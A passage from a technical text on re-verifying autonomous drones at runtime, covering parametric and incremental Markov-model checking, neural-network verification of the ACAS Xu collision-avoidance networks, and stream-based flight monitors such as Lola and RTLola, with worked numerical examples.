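The new term is the probability of getting from a to b by way of e. The fraction allows for the possibility that the system stays in e for several steps before it leaves. For the ten cells, the procedure goes like this:

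1. From "flying in cell 1", the drone moves straight on to cell 2 with probability 1 − p and lands with probability p. From "landed in cell 1", it continues to cell 2 with probability 0.9 and has hit the robot with probability 0.1.
2. Remove "landed in cell 1". The probability of getting from cell 1 to cell 2 becomes (1 − p) + p × 0.9 = 1 − 0.1p.
3. Do the same for the other nine cells.
4. Remove the flying states one by one. The probabilities along the route multiply.

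The result is

P(success) = (1 − 0.1p)¹⁰

The drone succeeds with 95% probability at p = 0.05, 86% at p = 0.15 (the limit from the grid example), and 74% at p = 0.30. If the permission rules require 90%, then 1 − 0.1p must be at least the tenth root of 0.9, about 0.9895, so p may be at most about 0.105. The drone could store that one number and compare its latest estimate of p with it.

The fraction in the elimination rule comes into play once the robot can arrive during the wait. Suppose that in each minute on the ground the link returns with probability p2, and that if it doesn't, the robot drives into the drone's cell with probability 0.02. The waiting state now leads back to itself with probability 0.98 × (1 − p2). Removing it gives the drone a probability of p2 / (0.02 + 0.98 × p2) of getting away safely, and the factor for each cell becomes

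1 − p + 0.9p × p2 / (0.02 + 0.98 × p2)

With p still at 0.05, the drone now has a 94% chance of success if p2 is 0.5, but only 89% if p2 is 0.1. It can therefore fall below a 90% requirement even though it loses its link no more often than before.

Calinescu and colleagues give a similar formula for a medical-assistance system that analyses patients' data and raises alarms. The probability that an analysis leads to a failed alarm is (1 − y) × 0.12 × x, where x is the failure rate of the alarm service and y is that of the analysis service. With their values of 0.04 for x and 0.0015 for y, the probability is 0.0048, just under the permitted 0.005. If x rose from 4% to 4.2%, the system would break its requirement. They write that deriving such formulas takes about as much computation as an ordinary check, while evaluating them takes very little, however large the original model was. On a drone,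 the evaluation would take a small fraction of a second, so t(re-check) would be a tiny part of the time budget.

The method works best when the decision policy is fixed. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues note in *Incremental Runtime Verification of Probabilistic Systems* that the parametric approach suffers an exponential blow-up on Markov decision processes. For example, if the drone could choose between two actions in each of the ten cells, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies, each with its own formula, and the best policy for a given p would be the one whose formula gave the highest value. Engineers can avoid this by preparing a few complete policies, such as the direct route, a route over the park and a return to base, and deriving one formula for each. The drone then evaluates only three formulas, but it may miss a better policy that nobody prepared.

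### Measuring p during the flight

The formula's result is only as accurate as its value of p. Calinescu and colleagues propose a continuous loop, which they call quantitative verification at runtime. The software monitors its surroundings, updates the probabilities in its model, checks the requirements again and, if one no longer holds, plans a change and carries it out. The loop can also detect some violations before they occur. For example, if the link is poor on the way to the customer, the drone can calculate before it heads home that the return flight would miss the 90% requirement.

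Evaluating the formula takes almost no time, but measuring a probability can take longer than the flight. Suppose the drone has crossed 20 cells and lost its link once. The obvious estimate is p = 1/20 = 0.05, which gives a 95% chance of success over the next ten cells. But the same record is compatible with much higher values of p. The usual 95% upper confidence limit is about 0.22, and at that value the chance of success is only 80%. To show with the same confidence that p is below 0.105, the drone would have to cross 28 cells without losing the link, nearly three complete deliveries.

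A sudden deterioration is just as hard to recognise. If p jumps from 0.05 to 0.30, the drone will lose its link after three or four cells on average. But even when p is 0.05, about 40% of ten-cell flights include at least one loss, so a single loss is weak evidence that p has risen. The drone would need to observe several losses, and each forces a landing that might hit the robot. A drone that measured signal strength could notice the problem sooner, but someone would first have to establish how signal strength relates to p.

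Calinescu and colleagues recommend Bayesian learning, which combines earlier data with new observations. This makes the estimate steadier but slower to change. Suppose ground tests covered 100 cells with 5 losses, and the drone now loses its link in 3 of 10 cells. Pooling the data gives p = 8/110 ≈ 0.07 and a success probability of 93%, so the drone is allowed to continue. Using only the ten new cells gives p = 0.30 and a success probability of 74%, so the drone is not allowed to continue. The pooled estimate is better if the three losses were bad luck, but the newer one is better if the drone has just flown behind a row of tall buildings. The formula can't be used to tell which case applies, so an engineer has to decide in advance how quickly old data should lose weight.

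*Supporting self-adaptation via quantitative verification and sensitivity analysis at run time*, by Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi, combines the runtime check with an analysis of how much errors in inputs such as p affect the result. In the ten-cell example, an error of 0.01 in p changes the probability of success by roughly one percentage point. The 0.1 probability that the robot is underneath is also an estimate. If it were 0.2, the probability of success at p = 0.05 would fall from 95% to 90%.

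The formula also multiplies the ten factors as if the cells were independent, and an average value of p doesn't reflect any dependence between them. Radio reception behind a tall building is likely to be poor in several neighbouring cells at once, so a drone that has just lost its link may be more likely than usual to lose it again.

### Solving the model again in the air

If the drone needs a new policy and not just a new number, it has to solve the Markov decision process again. *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (Hoffmann, Ireland and colleagues, 2016) shows how long this can take even for a simple mission. A simulated drone searches a small arena for three objects, picks them up and carries them to a drop site within 900 seconds. It may drop an object, run low on battery or make an emergency landing. The model has 116,191,709 states. The model checker PRISM needed 488 seconds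 to build it and then 298 to 813 seconds to check each property. Building the model and checking one property therefore took 13 to 22 minutes, while the mission itself lasts at most 15 minutes. Simulating the mission 10,000 times instead took more than two weeks.

The check put the probability that the drone completes its mission between 0.68 and 0.76. The result is a range because the model counts time in whole units, so Hoffmann and colleagues rounded the duration of each action both down and up and had the checker find the best and worst cases. If a permission rule required a probability of at least 0.7, the check would take the drone a quarter of an hour and still not establish whether the mission met the rule.

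The probabilities seem reasonable. *A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle* (Ireland, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2016) simulates the same drone in detail, including its rotors, sensors and flight control. The simulated mission times and failure rates agreed with PRISM's bounds. However, the simulated arena was an indoor laboratory measuring 4 by 7 metres, which is much more predictable than a street.

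*Incremental verification* saves time by reusing parts of an earlier check. Kwiatkowska and colleagues divide a Markov decision process into *strongly connected components*, which are groups of states that can all reach one another. They solve the components nearest the goal first and work backwards. When a probability changes, they re-solve only the component that contains it and the components that lead to it. If the effect of the change becomes smaller than the required accuracy, they can stop propagating it.

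They tried this on four standard models after changing the probabilities in three randomly chosen states. The table gives the times for the largest version of each.

| Model | States | Ordinary value iteration | By components, from scratch | By components, after a small change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement protocol using random coin flips | 2.26 million | 478 s | 9.4 s | 0.4 s |
| Protocol for assigning network addresses | 2.29 million | 575 s | 14.1 s | 1.9 s |
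| Simple model of Mars rover flight software | 2.96 million | 97 s | 14.9 s | 2.6 s |
| Wireless network with two stations | 1.30 million | 59 s | 8.1 s | 1.7 s |

All the times in the last column would be within the 50 seconds of the closed-zone example. Part of the improvement comes from dividing the model into components and solving them on several processor cores. Reusing old results made the check, on average, a little more than ten times as fast as the fastest method that starts from scratch. The computer had six cores and 32 gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for a small drone.

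The delivery drone is a less favourable case than these models. Changing three random states is a local change, but p1 appears in every state in which the drone is flying. If the signal weakens across the whole neighbourhood, every component changes, leaving little to reuse. Dividing the model into components may not help either. On a grid where the drone can fly back and forth and the robot can go anywhere, nearly every state can reach nearly every other, so most of the model is probably one large component. Including battery charge in the model would break up this component, because a drone at 60% can't get back to 61% in flight, but it would also multiply the number of states.

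A parametric formula therefore suits a quantity such as p that occurs everywhere in the model, while an incremental check is better when something changes in one place, such as when a new building blocks the signal in a single street.

Another way to save time is to reuse earlier results. Gerasimou, Calinescu and Banks, in *Efficient Runtime Quantitative Verification Using Caching, Lookahead and Nearly-Optimal Reconfiguration*, write that runtime verification often fails to respond as fast as real systems require. They tested remedies on a simulated underwater vehicle with three, four or six sensors. Every five seconds, the vehicle checks its requirements, then chooses its speed and which sensors to switch on. It must take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements every 10 metres and use no more than 120 joules on them. With *caching*, the vehicle stores recent results and looks them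 up if the same conditions return. With *lookahead*, it uses idle time to check conditions close to the present ones, in case they occur next. It can also stop searching once it finds a setting that meets the requirements and is nearly as good as the best.

A delivery drone could use the same methods while p drifts slowly from 0.05 to 0.06. But if a storm suddenly pushes p to 0.30, the answer is unlikely to be in memory or close to anything the drone has checked, so the drone would probably have to do the full calculation. Caching and lookahead therefore reduce the average time much more than the worst-case time. They would help the drone save power, but no one could approve it on the assumption that they would always let it meet a deadline.

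### How far a partial proof reaches

Bakirtzis and colleagues write that "scalability is not an issue within dynamic certification" because the formal model has to supply only part of the proof, and testing supplies the rest. The designer can leave out the details of flight control and model only the behaviour that could lead to a loss.

This division of labour is sensible before deployment. The grid model doesn't show that the drone can land accurately, but the engineers can test that in the industrial park. A partial model is also useful for finding bad designs. A policy that fails on a simple grid will probably fail in a real city, though success on the grid is much weaker evidence that it will work in one.

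But a partial model can still be very large. On a grid of 10 × 10 cells, the drone and the robot each have 100 possible positions, and the link is either up or down, which makes 20,000 states. Waiting on rooftops would require the model to include battery charge, which brings the total to 2 million if measured in steps of one per cent. A second ground robot brings it to 200 million. Judging by the figures from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a computer like theirs might solve the 2-million-state model in 10 to 20 seconds if it divides well into components, and in one to ten minutes by ordinary value iteration. With the second robot, the model would be larger than the one by Hoffmann and colleagues, which only partly described a drone in a small room.

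Designers can keep a model small by leaving out whatever they aren't studying. *Towards Integrating Formal Verification of Autonomous Robots with Battery Prognostics and Health Management* (2019) describes a model of an inspection drone that includes a detailed battery but typically has only about 100,000 states. Its designers wanted to study flat batteries, so they set the probability that any action fails to zero. That is reasonable for their purpose, but the model can't be used to study a drone that makes a forced landing, waits for its link and runs out of charge as a result. Studying that case would mean putting the failures back in, which would make the model larger.

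Bakirtzis and colleagues concede in a footnote that partial models can run into bottlenecks too, so their claim is better read as "a model can be useful without covering everything". That is true, but it doesn't make the check faster. A partial model also depends on testing to fill its gaps, and a drone that meets a new situation in flight can't first try out its response in an industrial park.

### Changes that no parameter covers

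A parameter lets engineers change a number in the model but not the connections between states. The method of Kwiatkowska and colleagues has the same restriction. A probability may change from 0.05 to 0.30, but not from 0 to 0.05, because the second change would add a new transition. If the model assumes a rooftop is always available and its owner then closes it, no value of p1 or p2 describes the new situation.

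Some methods can deal with structural changes if somebody knows where they may occur. Gainer and colleagues call the states that might change *volatile* and eliminate all the others first. Suppose cell 7 on the ten-cell route is next to a building site and may have to close. The engineers eliminate everything else and store

P(success) = (1 − 0.1p)⁹ × x

where x stands for whatever replaces cell 7. If the detour leads through three busy cells with the robot present 30% of the time, x is (1 − 0.3p)³. At p = 0.05 the drone still succeeds with a probability of 91%, so it may take the detour. At p = 0.10 the original route would have just met the 90% requirement, but the detour brings the figure down to 83%. The drone can work this out almost immediately. If cell 4 closes instead, the stored result is of no use, because the engineers have already merged cell 4 into the rest of the formula.

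The method of Forejt and colleagues handles changes in the conditions under which actions are available, such as the number of times a device may repeat a message. It rebuilds only the affected part of the model and starts the new calculation from the old best policy. For a series of Mars rover models, this cut building time from 4,376 to 358 seconds, but checking time only from 696 to 683 seconds. For the largest network-address models, with 3 to 6 million states, checking time fell from 9,334 to 4,218 seconds. If there were eleven of these models, one for each value of the setting that was varied, each still took about seven minutes on average, including building time. In this method, too, engineers have to name the changeable setting in advance.

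A new permission rule can alter the structure more thoroughly. Suppose an authority replaces "land where you are" with "return to base" whenever the link drops. In the ten-cell model, the drone now completes its delivery only if the link holds in every cell, so the formula becomes

P(success) = (1 − p)¹⁰

At p = 0.05, the probability of success falls from 95% to 60%, although the drone no longer makes forced landings on the robot. It falls because ¬Crash U Goal requires the drone to reach its goal as well as avoid a crash, so turning back safely counts as a failure. A program that only compared the new result with the 90% requirement would reject a rule that makes the street safer.

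If the engineers had foreseen the change, they could have stored both formulas and a separate one for the probability of a collision, and the drone could have switched between them as soon as the new rule arrived. Otherwise, a program might make the necessary change to the model in a few seconds, but the operator or the regulator has to decide which requirement should apply to a delivery that ends safely at the base.

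## Re-checking a collision-avoidance network after a change

Re-checking a retrained neural network needs different methods from the incremental ones for Markov models. When a building site closes one cell of a delivery route, engineers know which part of the Markov model to replace. A neural network computes its answers with thousands of numerical *weights*, which a training program adjusts until the answers fit a set of examples. Retraining can shift every weight a little, and no single weight stands for a rule or a situation, so engineers cannot pick out one part to re-check.

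### What the ACAS Xu networks compute

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its design centers on a very large table that lists the best advice for each kind of encounter, and researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table in much less memory. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested a new verification program on an early prototype made up of 45 such networks. These networks have since become a standard test for verification programs.

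Each network takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's relative heading, and the speeds of both. It outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and four for gentle or sharp turns to the left or right. The system issues the advice with the lowest score. It selects one of the 45 networks based on the previous advice and how soon the two aircraft will be at the same height.

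The network has 300 *units* in six layers between its inputs and outputs. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, then adds up the results and a constant. If the sum is positive, the unit passes it on and is called *active*. Otherwise, it passes on zero and is called *inactive*. Engineers call this kind of unit a ReLU, short for rectified linear unit.

One property that Katz and colleagues proved is that the network always advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. This means that "clear of conflict" has the lowest score for every combination of inputs within stated limits. Another property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is close and on a collision course. Distances and speeds vary continuously, so there are infinitely many input combinations, and tests can only sample them.

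### Why the cases multiply

If engineers knew which units were active, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and standard methods could quickly find its largest and smallest values. But a unit may be active for some inputs within the limits and inactive for others, and each of these undecided units doubles the number of cases. With 300 of them there would be 2³⁰⁰ cases (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), which is much the same problem as the state space explosion.

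Katz and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Earlier specialised tools had handled only very small networks, for example with a single layer of 10 to 20 units. Reluplex handled larger networks by postponing the splitting of units into active and inactive cases. It searches for a counterexample with linear arithmetic, lets some units temporarily break the ReLU rule, and corrects them one at a time. It splits a unit only when these corrections are not enough.

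### Bounding and splitting

The leading verifiers now use *branch and bound*. Suppose a toy network has one input x, the distance to the other aircraft in kilometres, which lies between 0 and 10. It has two units, a and b, and one score, y:

a = max(0, x − 4)

b = max(0, 6 − x)

y = a + b

The property is that y never exceeds 7. The verifier proceeds as follows:

1. It bounds the output. Neither a nor b can exceed 6, so y is at most 12. This doesn't prove the property, but it doesn't refute it either, because a reaches 6 only at x = 10 and b only at x = 0.
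2. It splits unit a. If a is inactive, x is at most 4. Then a is 0 and b is at most 6, so y is at most 6, which proves this case.
3. If a is active, x lies between 4 and 10. Then a is at most 6 and b at most 2, so the bound on y is 8, which is still too high.
4. It splits unit b, but only in the case where a is active. If b is active too, y = (x − 4) + (6 − x) = 2. If b is inactive, y = x − 4, which is at most 6. Both cases are within the limit, and the proof is complete.

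The verifier computed five bounds. The cases form a tree, and the three that needed no further split are its *leaves*.

Practical verifiers compute tighter bounds by tracking how the units depend on one another. Some split an input's range instead of a unit's, for example into distances below and above 5 kilometres. This works well for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but not for a camera image with thousands of pixels.

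### From days to seconds

The annual competition for neural-network verifiers still includes the original ACAS Xu properties. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 186 checks, covering four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each. According to the paper, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 the limit was 116 seconds per check, and three verifiers, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, completed all 186. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

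PyRAT took less than 2 seconds for most of the checks, 25.4 seconds for the slowest, and about five minutes in total. Vibecheck's slowest check took 18.1 seconds. These times exclude startup, which took 7.5 seconds for PyRAT and 1.7 seconds for Vibecheck. The verifiers ran on a server with a graphics processor and 128 gigabytes of memory, which few drones could carry.

Vibecheck is largely the work of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, which its developers used to build it in two months. It came second in the main competition. Any verifier can have bugs, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers there from one well-established verifier and 58 from another, but none from Vibecheck or PyRAT. In the long term, the organisers want verifiers to supply a proof whenever they report that a property holds, just as they already supply a counterexample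 when they report that it fails.

Verifiers are not as fast on every network as they are on ACAS Xu. On 60 deliberately difficult checks of image classifiers, the best verifier completed 38. Two networks with identical behaviour can also take different amounts of time to check. One set of tests in the competition, based partly on ACAS Xu, includes networks rewritten to have more undecided units but the same outputs, and PyRAT completed only 94 of the set's 120 checks. Engineers who retrain a network therefore can't assume that the new version will be as quick to verify as the old one, even if its advice hardly changes.

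### Keeping the old case splits

Suppose retraining changes the toy network's output to y = 1.1a + b. A verifier that started again would compute five bounds, as before. An incremental verifier keeps the old tree and computes bounds only for its three leaves. These are 6, 2.2 and 6.6, all below 7, so no further calculations are needed. If the new weight were 1.2, the bound in the last leaf would be 7.2, and x = 10 would be a real counterexample.

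A leaf can also fail because its bound is too loose. If the limit were 8 instead of 7, the original proof would have needed only the split of unit a, with bounds of 6 and 8. With the new weight of 1.1, the bound for the active case rises to 8.6, which is above the limit. The verifier then splits unit b in that case and gets bounds of 2.2 and 6.6, which complete the proof without splitting the other case further.

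This reuse is safe because the leaves together cover every possible input. If the new network satisfies the property in each leaf, it satisfies the property everywhere, whichever network the tree came from. A proof that uses a poorly suited tree is still valid, though it may take longer.

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, built a verifier called IVAN on this idea. IVAN also records how much each split improved the bounds on the old network. It removes the splits that helped little from the tree and favours the useful ones if it has to split again. In their worked example of a network with four units, checking the updated network from scratch requires calculating nine bounds, while reusing the tree requires five and reusing the reduced tree requires three.

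The tests of IVAN used networks compressed by rounding their weights to 16-bit or 8-bit integers. For ACAS Xu, IVAN was 9.5 times as fast overall as the same method starting from scratch on the 16-bit networks, and 3.1 times as fast on the 8-bit ones, where the rounding is coarser. The 16-bit checks that needed more than a few splits took 305 seconds from scratch and 32 seconds with IVAN. On image classifiers, the overall speed-up ranged from 1.25 to 4.4 times. The largest gain on a single check was from 75.5 to 1.7 seconds, where IVAN reduced the tree from 345 cases to 28. Easy checks became slightly slower because storing the tree takes time.

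Sometimes engineers can skip even the leaves. For changes to the last layer, Ugare and colleagues derive a limit below which the old tree is certain to work. For a network with one output, it is

largest safe change = smallest margin in any leaf ÷ largest size of the values entering the last layer

In the toy network with a limit of 7, the highest bound in any leaf was 6, which leaves a margin of 1. The values entering the last layer are at most 6 in size, so the last layer's weights can change by a total of 1/6, or about 0.17. The change from 1 to 1.1 is within this limit, so the property still holds and no new bound is needed. The change from 1 to 1.2 exceeds it. An engineer could store the limit with the proof and use it to accept small updates immediately. However, the formula doesn't cover changes to earlier layers, which compression and retraining usually alter as well.

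Newer verifiers have made this kind of saving less important for ACAS Xu. The older method took 305 seconds for the harder 16-bit checks, about as long as PyRAT took for all 186 original checks, though the networks and computers were different. Incremental verification is more useful for larger networks, where verifying from scratch still takes minutes or fails. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes a successor to IVAN that uses the old tree to estimate whether each case will need splitting and how far. The paper leaves open how to combine such reuse with the techniques that make verification from scratch fast.

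### When an old proof stops helping

Ugare and colleagues also changed every weight of five image classifiers at random. When they changed the weights by 2%, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times as fast as starting again. At 5%, it took almost twice as long as starting again on one network, and at 10%, it was slower on four of the five. The old splits no longer suited the new network, so IVAN checked cases that a fresh search would have avoided.

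IVAN is designed for an updated network with the same arrangement of units, the same property and the same range of inputs. Other changes need separate treatment:

| What changes | What engineers can reuse |
|---|---|
| The input range shrinks, or the limit becomes looser | the whole proof |
| The weights change slightly | the tree, after a new check of its leaves |
| The weights change a lot | usually nothing worth the time |
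| The property changes but the network doesn't | the tree as a starting point, if the new property is similar |
| The input range grows | splits of units; splits of inputs cover only the old range |
| The network gets a different arrangement of units | splits of inputs at most |

If x in the toy network can now reach 12 kilometres, the case "a active, b inactive" automatically includes the new distances. Its bound becomes 12 − 4 = 8, which shows that the property fails. A verifier that had split the input into 0 to 4, 4 to 6 and 6 to 10 kilometres would have no case for distances above 10, so it would miss the violation if it checked only the old leaves.

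More recent work reuses results when the question changes. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) applies the idea behind IVAN to a series of similar questions about one network, starting each search from the leaves of an earlier search. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) stores combinations of active and inactive units that can't occur together. In the toy network, a and b are never both inactive, because x would have to be both below 4 and above 6. This is true whatever limit the engineers set for y, but it may not be true after retraining. If unit b became max(0, 3 − x), both units would be inactive at x = 3.5, and a verifier that still excluded this combination could miss a violation there.

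### How quickly a change can get a verdict

Mitra (2021), in *Towards Continuous Assurance for Autonomy Software*, asks how quickly verification can produce a new verdict after a change in data, environment specifications or code. For comparison, Mitra cites Infer, a program that looks for errors in ordinary software such as WhatsApp. Infer examines each change programmers submit and reports back in about 10 to 15 minutes. Mitra argues that verification has to fit into the tools developers already use, and that new formal languages are "non-starters". At Amazon's cloud division, for instance, developers write specifications in the same language as their code. They can't use temporal logic this way, but four years of experience suggested that the convenience more than made up for it.

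For ACAS Xu, the three kinds of change lead to different amounts of work:

- **New data** leads to retraining and therefore to new weights. Checking the 186 cases again takes about five minutes on one server, which compares well with Infer. The training comes on top of that.
- **A new environment specification** changes the property or the input range. If other aircraft may now fly faster than the old limit, the verifier has to cover the additional speeds. The network may also need new training examples for them.
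- **New code** can change the result even if the weights stay the same. Most verifiers reason about exact numbers, while a computer rounds them, and different software may round differently. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to the limit can count as a violation with one program and not with another. They fixed the software version for the competition, so engineers would similarly have to check the version that runs on the aircraft.

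Enough servers working in parallel could complete all 186 checks, even the slowest, in about 33 seconds, including PyRAT's startup time. That would fit within the 50 seconds of the closed-zone example if the new weights were ready and the radio link were fast enough. However, engineers are more likely to update such a network between flights, when five minutes is fast enough.

The loop takes longer when a property fails, as it did in 47 of the 186 cases. Someone has to decide whether the counterexample describes a realistic encounter and whether the network's advice in it is dangerous. They can then retrain the network, restrict where the drone may fly or add a simpler component that can override the network in flight. After a repair, it makes sense to start with the case that contained the old counterexample, as *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks*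 (2023) does. If the method finds no counterexample there, it checks the other leaves, since a repair in one place can cause a violation in another.

### From the network to the aircraft

Proving all ten properties would not show that the drone avoids collisions, because each property concerns the advice for one set of inputs at one moment. Suppose the network outputs a left turn, then a right turn a second later, then another left. It never outputs "clear of conflict", so it satisfies the property about close aircraft, but the drone flies almost straight ahead. The system may also switch between several of the 45 networks during an encounter, and a proof about one network does not cover the others.

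The proof also doesn't check whether the inputs are accurate. If the sensor reports a distance of 3 kilometres when the true distance is 1, the network can give advice that suits the reported distance but not the true one. Mitra lists sensors, perception software and communication delays among the open challenges. The drone must also turn as quickly as its designers expected. Webster and colleagues' simulated aircraft at first turned more slowly than expected.

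Verifying the network together with the aircraft's motion is called *closed-loop* verification. The verifier has to track, over a period of time, how the network's advice moves the aircraft and how that movement changes the next inputs and advice. The competition's ACAS Xu checks are *open-loop*, meaning they cover only the step from inputs to advice.

Another set of tests in the same competition comes closer to checking a whole aircraft. It combines a network that controls a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) with a second network that predicts how the quadrotor moves in two dimensions. The property to verify is that the controller keeps the quadrotor stable within a certain region. Two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, completed all 80 checks, and the property held in 68. Engineers can therefore use the same branch-and-bound methods to answer simple questions about motion.

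Such a proof depends on how closely the second network approximates a real quadrotor's motion, just as the 500-foot result for VEC123 depended on the measured turn rate.

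## Monitors for research drones and an electric cargo drone

Engineers can rely less on models of the aircraft's motion if they also check the real flight as it happens. *Runtime verification* checks the current execution against a formal property, using a program called a *monitor*. The monitor receives readings from the drone's sensors and software and raises an alarm when they violate the property. It can keep up with the flight because it checks only what the drone does, not everything the drone could have done. A flight without alarms therefore doesn't prove that the next flight will satisfy the property.

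### Satisfied, violated or undecided

A model checker can examine whole paths, including endless ones, but a monitor has only the readings so far, so it needs three verdicts. A property is *satisfied* if it will hold however the flight continues, *violated* if it will fail regardless, and *undecided* if either is still possible.

The wording of a property determines which verdicts a monitor can give during the flight:

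| Property | When the monitor can report "satisfied" | When it can report "violated" |
|---|---|---|
| The drone is always inside the fence | never | as soon as the drone leaves |
| The drone eventually lands | at touchdown | never |
| The drone lands within 5 minutes | at touchdown, if it is in time | after 5 minutes |
| After every closure notice, the drone eventually diverts | never | never |
| After every closure notice, the drone diverts within 5 seconds | never | 5 seconds after a notice it hasn't obeyed |

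A monitor can't refute "eventually" in flight, because a drone that hasn't landed yet may still land. The fourth property has the same form as the diversion rule that Webster and colleagues wrote for VEC123. An exhaustive search can prove such a rule, but a monitor would stay undecided for the whole flight, because a late diversion is always possible and so is another notice. With a 5-second deadline, a monitor can detect when the rule is broken.

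No more readings arrive after the flight, so a program that reads the log can settle all five properties for that flight. Engineers can also write a property about the past, such as "At every moment so far, the drone has been inside the fence", which is either true or false at every moment of the flight.

### Why each step takes little time

A model checker may have to visit all 8,192 states of the toy drone with 13 yes/no facts, but a monitor follows only one path through them. At each step, it combines the new reading with a few stored values, then discards whatever it no longer needs. For "always inside the fence", it stores one bit recording whether the drone has ever left. For the 5-second rule, it stores the time of the earliest notice that the drone hasn't yet obeyed. For a two-minute average updated once a second, it stores 120 partial sums and 120 counts, no matter how often the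 sensor reports.

Before the flight, engineers can usually work out how much memory the monitor needs from the property it checks. If a formula compares each reading with the previous one, the monitor has to store one old reading. A formula can also refer to later readings if the monitor delays its verdict until they arrive. Looking 5 seconds ahead at 50 readings per second means waiting for 250 readings. The memory needed has no fixed limit if the formula can look any distance ahead, or if the monitor has to track any number of other aircraft.

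### Lola on the ARTIS research aircraft

Lola is a monitoring language based on *streams*, which are sequences of values that grow during the flight. Input streams contain the readings, and equations define output streams from these inputs, much as formulas define new columns in a spreadsheet. A *trigger* is a condition on the streams that raises an alarm when it is met.

In *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS*, Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues (2017) describe about a year's work on adding Lola to ARTIS, a family of unmanned research aircraft at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). They interviewed the engineers responsible for each component and wrote specifications with them. One specification detects sudden jumps in the GPS position. The monitor calculates how far the aircraft has moved since the last reading from both the coordinates and the measured speed, and reports a fault if the first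 distance exceeds the second by more than a metre. Another specification recognises flight phases by detecting 150 readings, or 3 seconds, in which the speed hardly varies. A third checks that the aircraft reaches the ground within 20 seconds of starting to land.

The monitor processed logs of simulated flights of up to 15 minutes within seconds and used less than 1.5 MB of memory. The team then ran it on a flight computer connected to a simulated world. The monitor shared a processor with the flight software and could have slowed it, but the software kept running at 50 cycles per second. The rate changed only when the monitor evaluated readings in batches of 100, and then by at most 0.3 cycles per second. The monitor did not fly in the study.

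### A specification in four lines

Lola assumes that all readings arrive together. On ARTIS, however, the GPS receiver reported 20 times a second and the motion sensor 100 times. RTLola, Lola's successor, lets each stream have its own timing. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring*, develop a specification that warns a drone about approaching aircraft. A simplified version, with distances in metres, looks like this:

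```
input gap : Float64
output closer := gap.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: gap) >= gap
output approaching @1Hz := closer.aggregate(over_exactly: 5s, using: forall).defaults(to: false)
trigger @1Hz approaching && gap.hold(or: 1000.0) < 100.0 "Aircraft approaching"
```

1. The first line declares an input stream, the distance to the other aircraft. It gets a new value whenever the sensor reports.
2. The second line compares the previous distance with the current one. The first reading has no predecessor, so the monitor compares it with itself.
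3. Once a second, the third line tests whether every comparison in the last 5 seconds came out true. This keeps one faulty reading from setting off the alarm. Until 5 seconds have passed, the result is "false".
4. The last line raises the alarm if the other aircraft has been approaching and its latest known distance is below 100 metres. Before the first reading arrives, the monitor assumes a distance of 1,000 metres.

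Because the second line uses >=, an unchanged distance also counts as "closer". If someone used the same specification for fixed obstacles, a drone hovering exactly 80 metres from a tree would set off the alarm. The engineers may or may not have intended this.

The fixed rate of once a second lets the monitor detect when a sensor freezes and stops sending readings, which would also stop a monitor that ran only when readings arrived. Under DLR's specification, for example, the monitor raises an alarm if the GPS receiver delivers fewer than 10 readings in 3 seconds.

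In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020) put RTLola monitors for DLR's superARTIS helicopter on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task. This way, the monitors don't share memory or processor time with the flight software. The three sets of specifications check individual sensors, compare sensors with one another and check for breaches of a *geofence*, a virtual boundary that the aircraft must not cross. Each set needs less than 600 bytes of memory and at most about 2.1 watts.

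The team tested these monitors by replaying recorded data. In the data from one flight, the monitor detected all 12 crossings of the fence. For another recording, the team had pushed an aircraft by hand across an enclosed backyard, where reflected GPS signals made the measured speed wrong by up to 1.5 metres per second. The monitor reported 113 violations by the GPS receiver alone and 36 disagreements between GPS and the motion sensor. Many of these had the same cause, such as too few satellites in range, so an operator who received every alarm separately might have struggled to see that there were only a few underlying problems. The flight test had not yet taken place when the paper appeared.

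### An alarm that leaves room to stop

DLR's fence monitor draws a line between the drone's last two positions and checks whether that line crosses a side of the fence, so it raises the alarm only when the drone is already outside.

Suppose a drone flies straight towards the fence at 15 metres per second. It can brake at 3 metres per second squared, and half a second passes between the alarm and the start of braking. The distance it needs is

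reaction: 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres

braking: 15² / (2 × 3) = 37.5 metres

total: 45 metres

If the monitor tests only "inside the fence", the drone comes to rest about 45 metres outside. Ten metres before the fence, it can no longer stop in time, but the verdict is still "undecided", because nothing in the formula rules out a drone that stops instantly. To get an earlier alarm, engineers have to put the stopping distance into the property:

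always: distance to fence > 0.5 × v + v² / (2 × 3)

where v is the speed towards the fence. The required distance falls to about 7 metres at 5 metres per second and rises to about 198 metres at the MK30's top speed. A fixed margin that is wide enough for the fast drone would keep the slow one needlessly far from the fence.

This property depends on a small model of the aircraft's motion, so it can fail for the same reasons as the larger models. If a heavy load reduces the braking to 2 metres per second squared, the drone needs about 64 metres and stops 19 metres outside. Even with normal braking, the margin has to be 60 metres if the monitor checks the distance only once a second, because the drone may fly another 15 metres before the next check.

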